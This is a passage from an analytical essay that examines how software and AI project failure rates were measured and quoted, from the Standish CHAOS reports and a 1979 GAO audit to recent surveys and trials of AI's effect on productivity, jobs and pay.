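Johnson's other answers to critics in effect defended judgement over rules. He disliked people adding challenged projects to failed ones, because a project that overruns by $1 million may deliver more value than one that finishes on budget. He said that a project could miss all three targets and still be a "very vibrant, successful project". He told Hartmann that Standish classified projects by asking how a reasonable person would categorise them, and that its staff phoned respondents about answers that looked wrong or left those answers out.

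All of this is sensible for understanding individual projects, but it makes the percentages harder to interpret, because Standish staff evidently didn't follow the published definitions. A reader can't tell how many projects they moved from one category to another, or whether their idea of a reasonable person changed between 1994 and 2006.

The definition of failure changed. In 1994, it covered only projects that a company had cancelled during development. By 2006, Johnson was also counting projects that had been finished but never used, which should have raised the failure rate. The reported rate fell instead, from 31 percent in 1994 to 23 percent in Standish Group's *Extreme CHAOS* (2001) and 18 or 19 percent by the mid-2000s. Projects may really have improved, but over the same period Standish replaced its mass mailing with a standing panel of around 3,000 members, who joined partly to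 see the data.

In 2015, Standish stopped requiring a successful project to deliver all its planned features and required a satisfactory result instead. Projects still had to be on time and on budget. Jennifer Lynch of Standish said in InfoQ's *Standish Group 2015 Chaos Report* (2015) that the firm had seen many projects meet all three of the old targets and still give the organisation nothing of value, or leave users and sponsors unhappy. Standish recalculated its results for the previous five years under the new definition, so the change did not create a false trend over that period.

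The new definition is better because software that does what people need is a more useful goal than software that matches an old list. But the definition doesn't address Eveleens and Verhoef's objection, since Firm B, with its doubled budgets, would still be rated fully successful as long as its customers were content.

Outsiders had no access to Standish's data for 22 years. In March 2016, as Johnson and Mulder described, Standish and the Antwerp Management School set up a consortium that let only member universities use the database for research and teaching. This concession came long after the early figures had gone into government reports.

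### The audit of nine contracts

An older statistic about wasted software came from a biased sample and was quoted without that caveat. In November 1979, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published *Contracting For Computer Software Development*. Its auditors examined nine federal software contracts worth $6.8 million in total. One was for a payroll system that never paid anyone. Another produced a $2 million management system that the contracting agency replaced with a $20,000 system of its own.

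| What became of the $6.8 million | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered but never successfully used | $3.2 million | 47% |
| Paid for but not delivered | $1.95 million | 29% |
| Used, but extensively reworked or later abandoned | $1.3 million | 19% |
| Usable after changes | $198,000 | 3% |
| Usable as delivered | $119,000 | 2% |

The auditors warned twice that these nine cases were not representative, since some had come to their attention because they were failures. The same report has much better evidence about federal contracts in general, from questionnaires the GAO sent to 113 federal officials with experience of software contracts. Of the 112 who answered a question about software that an agency pays for but never uses, 78 percent said this was very rare or never happened, and nobody called it very common. It had happened in five of the nine cases.

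The officials reported many other problems. Half said that cost overruns happened more than half the time, and 62 percent said the same of delays. Those answers would have made a good case for reform, but the $6.8 million table was more striking.

By 1986, Brad Cox had used the nine-case percentages in a book to argue that the industry needed object-oriented programming, then a new way of organising code. In 1992 a reader asked on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, whether anyone had repeated the inquiry. John Foster, a researcher at British Telecom, replied with the GAO report in front of him. Foster (1992), *Re*, pointed out that the first two percentages were the wrong way round and that the cases were "bound to look bad" because that was largely why the auditors had selected them. He had heard the numbers "quoted in support of most new ideas".

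The numbers seem to have kept circulating in a new form after that correction. stevej (2013), a blogger, repeated a claim that the US Department of Defense had analysed $35.7 billion of software spending in 1995 and found 2 percent usable as delivered, 23 percent usable after modification, and 75 percent never used or cancelled. Grouping the GAO's nine contracts in roughly the same way gives 2, 22 and 76 percent. A separate defence study could have produced such similar figures by chance, but it is much more likely that somebody attached the 1979 percentages to a defence budget. If so, the percentages also describe the wrong kind of software, because the GAO deliberately left weapons systems out of its review.

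People cited the GAO table as proof of a general software crisis through the 1980s, until a researcher reread the report and found the warning. Standish published its first CHAOS report not long after the GAO figures fell from favour, and Glass saw a parallel between the two.

### What better studies found

Several research teams tried to produce a failure rate that others could check. Their studies have weaknesses, mostly because they also rely on reports from people in the projects, but the teams state their questions and samples.

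Sauer, Gemino and Reich studied UK projects in *The Impact of Size and Volatility on IT Project Performance* (2007). According to Vinson (2007), in *How many of your IT projects fail*, they had data on 412 projects, whose managers had led projects for nine years on average. They grouped projects by how far each one missed its targets, in either direction, instead of by whether it missed them, so a project that finished 3 percent over budget could count as a good one. They found that 67 percent of projects came close to their budget, schedule and scope targets, and about 9 percent were abandoned. They called this a complete reversal of Standish's finding that around 67 percent of projects failed or were challenged.

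The reversal has at least two causes. Allowing small misses moves many projects from "challenged" to "good", as it would for all three of Firm A's challenged projects. The respondents were also experienced project managers, who probably run better projects than average and were grading their own work, while Standish had asked executives about projects that other people ran. The true rate for British projects at the time was probably worse than 67 percent.

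El Emam and Koru ran the same web survey of IT departments around the world in 2005 and 2007 for *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008). Organisations cancelled about 16 percent of projects in the 2005 survey and 12 percent in the 2007 survey, compared with 31 percent in Standish's figures for 1994. When El Emam and Koru also counted completed projects that performed poorly, the failure rate was about 34 percent in 2005 and 26 percent in 2007. They concluded that talk of a software crisis was perhaps exaggerated and that most projects deliver, but that the overall failure rate was still arguably high for an applied discipline.

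The study's main strength was that it asked the same questions in both rounds of the survey. But with samples of a few hundred projects or fewer, the drop from 16 to 12 percent could be due to chance, so the survey doesn't show that things were improving.

Failure rates depend heavily on the criterion used. In 2005 surveys by Cutter Consortium, an IT advisory firm for which El Emam also analysed data, the failure rate was 27 percent for customer satisfaction, 28 percent for product quality, 32 percent for staff productivity, 50 percent for budget and 55 percent for schedule. If all five rates describe the same projects, at least 28 percent of projects ran late and still satisfied the customer. Standish would have classed all of these as challenged.

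These studies suggest that companies cancelled around 10 to 15 percent of their IT projects in the 2000s, and that perhaps as many again ended badly. The combined share is well below the 84 percent that people took from Standish, although people involved in the projects judged which ones had ended badly.

### The few projects that go very wrong

A failure rate counts every failure once, whether it cost $50,000 or $50 million. In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared the budgets and actual costs of 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27 percent, not far from the 33 percent in the older surveys. But one in six projects went over budget by 200 percent on average and over schedule by almost 70 percent.

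If a sixth of projects have an average overrun of 200 percent, they alone add 33 points to the overall average. For the overall figure to be only 27 percent, the other five-sixths must have finished about 8 percent under budget on average. A company that starts six projects budgeted at $1 million each would expect five of them to cost about $920,000 and one to cost $3 million, neither of which is close to the average of $1.27 million.

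A manager who sets aside a reserve of 27 percent for each project won't need it for most of them, and it will be far too small for those that go badly wrong. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's main example was the clothing company Levi Strauss, where a software project with a budget of about $5 million led to a charge of $192.5 million against earnings. The overrun in such cases includes damage outside the project, such as lost orders when a new system stops a warehouse from shipping.

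Most of the projects in the sample belonged to public agencies, largely in the US, and the average project cost $167 million, so the result applies more to big systems than to the work of a ten-person software team. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and four co-authors returned to the subject in 2022 with 5,392 projects and found that cost overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which larger values become rarer only slowly. An overrun of ten times the typical size would practically never happen under a bell curve, but under a power law it is only uncommon, and somebody who runs enough projects should plan for one.

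The researchers suggested a cause and tested it in a computer simulation. The parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part can force changes in several others, and each of those can force more. Most of these chains of changes end quickly, but a few spread through the whole system.

This result also affects how much the average from a small survey can show. A survey of 20 projects has about a 3 percent chance of including none from the worst sixth, and a fair chance of including only one or two. The average would then look reassuring, while the next 20 projects might include one that costs more than all the others together. The result also helps explain why surveys that count failures and studies that add up money can leave such different impressions of the same industry.

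### The faults

Some of the faults raised in this debate are certain, while others are strongly suspected, such as the 1994 survey having asked for failure stories. Any survey of projects can have these faults.

1. **Choosing cases because they went wrong.** The GAO did this openly with its nine contracts, and Standish may have done it by asking executives for failure stories. A larger sample does not remove the bias.
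2. **A low response to an open invitation.** People with a bad project to describe may be more likely to answer, and nobody can correct for this without knowing who did not reply.
3. **Keeping the method secret.** Other researchers could not check how Standish drew its sample, and the firm's published definitions did not match how its staff classified projects.
4. **An ambiguous measure.** "189 percent" meant two different things within one document, and half of the people who repeated it chose the larger.
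5. **Counting misses in one direction only.** Padded estimates then pass as success, and an unbiased forecaster fails about half the time on cost alone.
6. **Judging a project by its first estimate instead of its value.** A late system that customers like is a failure by this test, and a punctual one that nobody needs is a success.
7. **Adding partial failures to total ones.** Standish's 31 percent became 84 percent once people included every project that was late, over budget or short of a feature.
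8. **Comparing years across a change of definition or sample.** The fall in Standish's failure rate after 1994 may reflect better projects, a different group of respondents, or both.
9. **Reporting a rate without the sizes of the losses.** One project in six accounted for more than the whole average overrun in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data.
10. **Losing the caveat on the way.** The GAO's warning was in the same report as its table, and most people who quoted the table left it out.

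## Do AI projects fail more often than other IT projects?

The RAND report that made the 80 percent figure famous also said that AI projects fail at twice the rate of IT projects without AI. RAND repeated the comparison in an email newsletter, and other writers soon treated it as fact. MyBusinessFuture printed "Twice the failure rate of conventional software projects" under its 80.3 percent figure. *Agile System Development Lifecycle for AI Systems* (2025), an academic paper, quotes RAND's sentence to argue that AI projects need a new development method.

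RAND's researchers interviewed engineers about the causes of failure and took the failure rates for AI and other IT projects from other sources, so their comparison is only as reliable as those two figures.

### Where the two rates came from

The closest earlier match to RAND's comparison is in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* (Bojinov, 2023), a Harvard Business Review article published late that year, while RAND was still conducting its interviews. Bojinov wrote that some estimates put the failure rate of AI projects "as high as 80%", which was "almost double the rate of corporate IT project failures a decade ago". RAND may have taken its comparison from this sentence, but the only evidence is the similar wording.

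If RAND's claim came from Bojinov's, it became stronger. Bojinov gave 80 percent as the top of a range, but RAND wrote "more than 80 percent". RAND also wrote "twice" where Bojinov wrote "almost double", and left out "a decade ago", so a comparison between AI projects in the early 2020s and IT projects from around 2013 reads as a comparison between two kinds of project today.

Bojinov gives no source or definition for either rate. His article is mostly advice on choosing, testing and introducing AI products, and the 80 percent figure appears in its introduction. LexisNexis (2025) nevertheless wrote on its blog that four in five AI projects fail "according to a report in the Harvard Business Review".

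The two rates are probably also based on different definitions of failure. If the 80 percent comes from the surveys that Kahn mentioned in Fortune, it reflects business leaders' disappointment with financial returns. Surveys of IT projects usually asked whether a project was cancelled or missed its budget and schedule.

### Which IT failure rate is 40 percent?

If 80 percent is twice the rate for IT projects, then 40 percent of IT projects fail. Published rates run from 5 to 84 percent, depending on the definition. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails* conservatively estimated that organisations completely abandon 5 percent of projects before or shortly after delivery. Its author, an IT consultant, believed the true rate was 15 to 20 percent for projects of $10 million or more. IP Carrier (2024), a blog, compared RAND's claim with a much higher rate of 71 percent for expensive IT projects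 that "fail or partially fail".

| Source of the IT rate | What counts as failure | IT rate | 80% is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standish Group, 1994 | Cancelled, late, over budget or short of features | 84% | 0.95 |
| IP Carrier, 2024 | Complete or partial failure, expensive projects | 71% | 1.1 |
| Standish Group, 1994 | Cancelled | 31% | 2.6 |
| El Emam and Koru, 2005 and 2007 | Cancelled, or finished but performed poorly | 26–34% | 2.4–3.1 |
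| IEEE Spectrum | Abandoned, projects of $10 million or more | 15–20% | 4–5 |
| El Emam and Koru, 2005 and 2007 | Cancelled | 12–16% | 5–7 |
| IEEE Spectrum | Abandoned, conservative rate for all projects | 5% | 16 |

None of these rates is 40 percent. Depending on which rates a writer compares, the table could be used to claim that AI projects fail sixteen times as often as other IT projects or slightly less often.

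Matching the definitions more closely doesn't settle the question. S&P Global's respondents said their companies abandoned 46 percent of AI proofs of concept, around three to four times El Emam and Koru's cancellation rate for IT projects. But a proof of concept comes much earlier than a project under development. The infrastructure leaders Gartner surveyed in late 2025 said 20 percent of their AI use cases failed outright, which is below El Emam and Koru's 26 to 34 percent for cancelled and poorly performing projects combined. But these figures are almost twenty years apart, and El Emam and Koru's covers all kinds of software, while Gartner's covers only AI in IT departments.

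In a more recent BCG survey on technology projects in general, nearly half of respondents said that more than 30 percent of their organisation's projects ran late or over budget, and almost one in five put the share above 50 percent. These figures cover delays and overruns, so they can't be compared with an 80 percent failure rate. BCG also found no correlation between a company's project management method and its projects' success, although 64 percent of respondents said their IT teams already used some version of agile development, which builds software in short rounds with frequent feedback. This finding is a problem for the academic paper that quoted RAND, because that paper proposes an agile method for AI.

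It would not be surprising if AI projects failed more often. *AI Strategy* (2026), a paper on how companies should choose AI products, argues that AI projects are far more uncertain than the projects managers are used to. A team building a payroll system knows that the calculations can be done, but a team building a model to predict which customers will leave may have good data and still find that nobody can predict this accurately enough to be useful. The paper adds that generative AI hides this difficulty.

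A company's experience also matters. Melbourne Business School's *Why do analytics and AI projects fail* estimated a failure rate of about 90 percent for "analytically immature" organisations, which lack most of what such projects need, and about 40 percent for mature ones. For these to average 80 percent, immature organisations would have to run four out of five projects. The estimates come from a review of articles and conversations with practitioners, not from a count of projects. The school also describes mature organisations partly as those that have already gained some commercial benefit from analytics, so they would have a lower failure rate almost by definition. Still, a difference of that size among AI projects would be larger than the supposed difference between AI and other IT projects.

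AI projects and other IT projects are also getting harder to tell apart. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. A booking system that an AI agent wrote could count as an AI project or as an ordinary IT project.

### Do the AI figures repeat the old faults?

The table lists the ten faults of the older IT surveys. The AI figures include the famous percentages and the main results of the analysts' surveys.

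| Fault in the IT surveys | AI figures that share it | AI figures that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases because they went wrong | Possibly Gartner's 50%, if it comes from projects analysed for the causes of abandonment | S&P Global's 42% and 46% |
| Relying on whoever chose to answer | Challapally and colleagues' 95%; Wing's 50% | None clearly; McKinsey corrects only for differences between countries |
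| Keeping the method secret | RAND's 80%; Gartner's 85%, 50% and 40%; VentureBeat's 87% | S&P Global's 42% and 46%; Korst and Puntoni's 74% |
| Using an ambiguous measure | Challapally and colleagues' 95% (six versions of success); ISG's 31% (companies or projects) | S&P Global's 46%, which has a published question |
| Counting misses in one direction only | IBM's 25% and Gartner's 28%, since a low target is easy to meet | S&P Global's 46%, which involves no target |
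| Judging by the first estimate instead of value | IBM's 25% and Gartner's 28% | McKinsey's 37%; Korst and Puntoni's 74% |
| Adding lesser failures to total ones | Challapally and colleagues' 95% and BCG's 60%, which include firms that hardly tried | Gartner's 20%, which covers outright failures |
| Comparing years across a change of definition | RAND's "twice the rate" | McKinsey's EBIT figures for 2025 and 2026 |
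| Giving a rate without the sizes of the losses | All of them | None |
| Losing the caveat on the way | RAND's 80% ("by some estimates"); Gartner's 85% ("through 2022"); Challapally and colleagues' 95% ("directionally accurate") | No widely quoted figure |

S&P Global's survey is the strongest of these sources, mainly because the company published its question, sample and dates, though it still relies on managers' estimates. The 80, 85 and 87 percent figures avoid some faults, such as poorly selected respondents and misread questions, only because they have no survey behind them. In that respect they are weaker than Standish's, which came from 365 replies to a questionnaire.

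*What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* concludes that failure rates have not improved. It charts the rates from 2016 to 2024 as a "failure rate flatline", even though its caption says they measure "distinct phenomena".

### Approved projects and cheap trials

The surveys differ most in what they count as a project. IT projects in the older surveys usually had a budget, a schedule and an approved list of features. The projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's study cost $167 million on average. The AI figures often cover pilots and proofs of concept that cost a tiny fraction of that.

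Organisations usually reject some ideas on paper before they approve a large IT project, and surveys of IT projects don't count those rejections. Suppose two companies each start with 50 ideas and end up with 8 working systems. The first is considering ordinary software. It rejects 40 ideas after reading the proposals, approves 10 and later cancels 2, so its failure rate is 20 percent. The second is considering AI tools. It runs a small trial of all 50 ideas and stops 42, so its failure rate is 84 percent.

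IT surveys also mostly judged projects by budget and schedule, while the AI figures are often based on whether a project raised profit. Large IT projects might look much worse if they were judged by profit. IP Carrier quotes a McKinsey finding that large IT projects run 45 percent over budget on average and deliver 56 percent less value than predicted. A $20 million project with those results would cost $29 million and bring less than half the expected benefit. That is hardly a success, but it would not appear in a count of cancelled projects.

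### When a 90 percent failure rate makes money

A firm can have a higher pilot failure rate than another and still make more money. Two hypothetical firms, C and D, each run 20 pilots at $100,000 apiece, and a pilot fails if it earns nothing.

| | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 20 pilots | $2 million | $2 million |
| Pilots that succeed | 2 | 10 |
| Earnings per success | $3 million | $150,000 |
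| Total earnings | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Net result | $4 million gain | $500,000 loss |
| Failure rate | 90% | 50% |

A pilot is worth running, on average, if its chance of success times the earnings from a success is more than its cost. Firm C breaks even if 3.3 percent of its pilots succeed ($100,000 divided by $3 million), which is a failure rate of almost 97 percent. Firm D needs 67 percent of its pilots to succeed to break even, but only 50 percent do.

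The example favours Firm C in two ways. The earnings leave out the cost of putting the two successful tools into production, which would wipe out the whole gain if it came to $2 million each. Gartner describes systems that were affordable as trials but ruinously expensive with thousands of users, which suggests that this can happen. Firm C also needs enough pilots. If each has a 10 percent chance of success and they are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. For a smaller firm that can pay for only five pilots, the chance that all fail is 59 percent. Pilots in the same company share data, staff and managers, so they are likely to fail together more often than this calculation allows.

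Firm C makes money because it stops the other 18 pilots early. If it instead spent another $500,000 on each of nine of them to bring them into production, and they earned nothing there, the extra $4.5 million would turn its $4 million gain into a $500,000 loss. Yet the share of pilots abandoned before production would fall from 90 to 45 percent, which a survey like S&P Global's would record as an improvement.

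*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes controlled experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards staying committed to failing new products. Neither better information nor asking executives to set their own decision rules at launch did much to reduce the bias. A very low abandonment rate may therefore mean that a company picks its projects well or that its managers struggle to end failing ones.

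Some trials could end much sooner. Bojinov and his colleagues reanalysed a two-week Netflix experiment and found that a statistical method for continuous monitoring would have stopped it after one day.

### Pilots that taught nothing

Many failed trials don't answer a question, which weakens the case for running cheap ones. A company may find out three months into a pilot that it doesn't have the data, that no department wants to own the tool, or that nobody can say what the tool is for. The engineers RAND interviewed blamed failures mostly on problems like these. The company might have discovered them with a few phone calls, for almost nothing.

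*AI Strategy* distinguishes data certainty, which is whether a firm has the right inputs, from scientific certainty, which is whether a model can predict accurately enough even with those inputs. A firm can often check the first before it starts, but it may need a trial to find out about the second.

Pilots can also reveal how people respond to a tool, which is hard to predict on paper. At LinkedIn, Bojinov led a team whose internal tool cut data analysis from days to a few hours in early tests, but few people used it after the launch. This disappointing result led the team to discover that the intended users didn't understand the tool, so the team wrote materials explaining how it worked.

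In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) treat abandoning an AI project as neither good nor bad in itself, since it can prevent a useless system or end a valuable one. They list dozens of reasons for abandonment from academic papers, journalism and industry reports. Some are results of the project, such as a model that performs too poorly or a pilot that few people use. Others are signs that the project was not ready to start, such as data that are too hard to collect, undefined criteria for success or too little support from leaders.

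Surveys rarely separate the two. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), a software company's press release from November, gives "unclear business value" as the reason. That could describe a company that tested an agent properly and found little benefit, or one that had never decided what benefit it wanted. A day later, Hale's TechRadar article *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (2026), apparently about the same survey, gave the reason as "unclear goals", which fits only the second company. The headline also referred to AI projects in general instead of agent projects.

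Public records can't fill the gap, because small trials that end quietly seldom get into the news. Chappidi and Singh searched a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. The system was already in use in 85 percent of these cases, and only 5 percent ended at the pilot stage.

A company's own files would be better evidence. The most useful document is a note written before the pilot that states the question, what would count as success and who would decide. The firm learned something from a pilot that missed a written target, but probably not from one that had no target. The files should also show why each pilot stopped and whether anyone could have known the reason on the first day. A firm that learns should not keep stopping pilots for the same reason. If six in a row end for lack of data, the firm may have learned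 something from the first, but it wasted the other five.

Suppose six of Firm C's 18 failures were of this avoidable kind, and a $5,000 check on each idea would have caught them. Checking all 20 ideas costs $100,000 and saves $600,000. Removing this waste raises the firm's gain from $4 million to $4.5 million but only lowers its failure rate from 90 to 86 percent (12 of 14 pilots).

### Two older failure rates that researchers checked

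Managers have long heard that 70 percent is the failure rate for change programmes, which are efforts to reorganise a company or alter how it works. Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail* (2011), reviewed five publications that gave the figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail*, the version most people cite comes from a 2000 Harvard Business Review article, which called the figure a "brutal fact" and gave no source.

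Burnes and Jackson (2011) wrote in *Success and failure in organizational change* that there was "substantial evidence" for the figure, shortly before Hughes's review appeared in the same journal. A decade later, Hughes found that the editors of a special issue on organisational change had cited his own paper as a source for the claim that change fails.

Studies contradict the belief that 80 percent or more of new products fail. Castellion and Markham's *New Product Failure Rates* (2013) points to research since 1977 that puts the rate at 40 percent or less, and says the higher number survives because of its emotional appeal and the self-interest of people who repeat it. The claim that AI projects fail at twice the rate of other IT projects is closer to the change-programme figure, because it has no good evidence behind it but nobody has produced a sound count that contradicts it.

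Writers who know about the lower failure rate sometimes keep using the higher one. In *85 Percent of New Food Products Fail*, a page promoting a university course in product development, Aronoff allows that the real rate may be closer to 40 percent but says this doesn't change the underlying story. That may be true for the course's main lesson, that research and testing help, but the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to launch. A product that costs $100,000 to launch and brings in $200,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails would bring in $120,000 on average at a 40 percent failure rate and $30,000 at 85 percent.

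## What do better data show about returns from AI in firms?

Nobody has counted AI projects the way researchers have counted new products, but central banks, statistical agencies and economists have gathered data on AI in firms using samples and methods that outsiders can inspect. Most of these data cover output per worker, jobs, pay and spending, so they provide only an indirect test of some headline failure rates and no test of others.

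### What executives tell central banks

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their business. They added the questions to four standing surveys, three of which central banks run. For the American and British surveys, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and pay them nothing. In paid online surveys of senior executives, impostors can make up 80 percent of respondents, by one estimate the researchers cite. The researchers also found that, over ten years, the growth in sales and jobs that American and British respondents reported closely followed official statistics on national output and private employment.

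Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 percent said it had not affected employment. Executives who reported an effect could say whether it was positive or negative, and whether it was small (below 5 percent) or large (above 5 percent). The researchers counted small effects as 2.5 percent and large ones as 7.5 percent, and estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29 percent. The average would be roughly the same if 11 percent of firms had a small gain and the rest had none.

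The 89 percent of firms that reported no effect includes firms that don't use AI. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, about 16 percent of users (11 out of every 69) saw one. McKinsey's 37 percent is higher, but McKinsey asked about any contribution to EBIT, and many of its respondents worked at very large companies. Some people quote "over 80%" instead of 89 because the first version of the abstract used that wording, which Yotzov and colleagues later changed to nine in ten.

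These executives know their firms well, but they can't see what sales would have been without AI. If a new product and higher demand raise sales per employee by 6 percent in a year, a half-point contribution from AI is almost impossible to notice, and "no impact" is a natural answer.

The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. They have a good record of forecasting their own sales a year ahead, but the effect of a new technology is harder to forecast. Employees in a parallel American survey expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, so at least one group is wrong about the direction. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on a separate survey of nearly 750 corporate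 executives, also found little sign of an overall fall in employment in the near term.

### Who uses AI, and who stops?

The US Census Bureau surveys a far larger group, a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. It splits them into six panels and contacts each panel every 12 weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of businesses had used AI in the two weeks up to 3 May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was 37 percent.

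How can the share of firms using AI be 20 percent in one survey and 69 percent in another? Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from late 2025:

| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Survey of individuals | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, the American part of Yotzov and colleagues' data | Workforce at firms that use AI | 78% |

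Most of the gap comes from firm size. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. A survey that gives every firm the same weight therefore mostly reflects very small businesses. Yotzov and colleagues describe their 78 percent for the US as a share of firms, but Allen treats it as a share of employment, and that reading is easier to reconcile with the Census figure.

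The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used ChatGPT to draft job adverts would probably have answered no. The bureau now asks about AI use in any business function.

About four in five American firms don't use AI, so a failure rate calculated across all firms can be around 80 percent even if no project has failed.

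The Census Bureau has also asked firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which gives a rough measure of how many stop. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) draws on about 164,500 responses from the winter of 2023–24. Of the firms then using AI, 68 percent expected to be using it six months later, 14.5 percent expected not to be, and 17.6 percent didn't know. Firms that expected to stop had 22 employees on average, compared with 34 for all AI users.

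Those are intentions, and they come from a time when only about 5 percent of firms used AI. Total use has grown since, so more firms have started using AI than have stopped, but the total doesn't show how many stopped. The Census Bureau contacts the same firms four or five times a year, so it could find out by comparing each firm's answers over time.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports on the bureau's latest AI supplement, which ran from November 2025 to early 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 percent of those invited. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Firms that used AI more widely also performed better commercially, but successful firms may simply have had more money and time to spend on it.

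### How a trial separates a tool's effect from everything else

Suppose the insurer from earlier gives its claims handlers the letter-drafting tool and introduces a simpler claim form during the next six months. By the end, each handler answers 24 letters a day instead of 20. The simpler form would have sped up the work anyway, so the tool doesn't account for the whole 20 percent gain.

If the insurer had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the handlers, both halves would have had the new form, the same managers and the same season. With enough people, random assignment also spreads fast and slow workers about evenly between the halves. If the half with the tool answers 24 letters a day and the other half answers 22, the tool's effect is two letters, or 9 percent, and the other two letters came from something else.

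Companies often refuse to assign a tool to teams at random but introduce it in stages, so researchers can use the teams still waiting as the comparison group. They compare how much each group changed, so the result isn't distorted if the first teams were already faster. But it can overstate the tool's effect if those teams were already improving faster, for instance because the company started with its most ambitious managers.

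Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used the staged rollout of an AI assistant to study 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company, beginning in 2020. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) reports that average efficiency rose 14 percent, with gains of up to 34 percent for novices. The gain appeared in the second month and lasted to the end of the study. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it for longer kept more of their improvement, which suggests they had learned from it.

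This is strong evidence that a tool can produce returns in one job at one company. Support work consists of many similar tasks that managers can count, and the assistant was available throughout the day. The study doesn't show what happened to the company's profit.

### Software developers and the problem of measuring them

The best-known trial with a negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

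METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to speed developers up. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR considers even this result unreliable, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent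 on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

So random assignment works only if people accept the condition they are assigned. Surveys avoid that problem, but respondents may overstate their gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast and, depending on the question, raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions about value. METR was able to check the published work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Its own staff, who knew about the 40-point error, reported the smallest gains of any group.

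Records of finished work avoid that kind of error, and those from AI companies point to large gains in 2026. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had in 2021–24. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if each line of code was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one person produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. An insurer's IT department is unlikely to see the same gains, because AI companies build the tools and employ people who are unusually good at using them.

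Public bodies have had more modest results. Researchers followed 39 developers in the IT department of Norway's welfare agency from September 2023 to May 2025. They found no significant change in the amount of code submitted by those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, though every Copilot user reported feeling more productive.

The UK government gave Microsoft's office assistant, also called Copilot, to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. An evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that such savings had made staff more productive. The 26-minute estimate is weak evidence on its own, because the developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed.

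### Do the gains reach pay, hours or output?

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, such as accounting, customer support and software development. The researchers linked the survey answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, so they did not have to rely on workers' own reports of these outcomes. They then compared how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT came out for chatbot users and similar non-users.

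Pay and hours had not changed. The estimated effects centred on zero and were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day, and of workplaces where the employer encouraged use, supplied the tools and trained the staff. Yet in those workplaces, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

In the study, about 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use.

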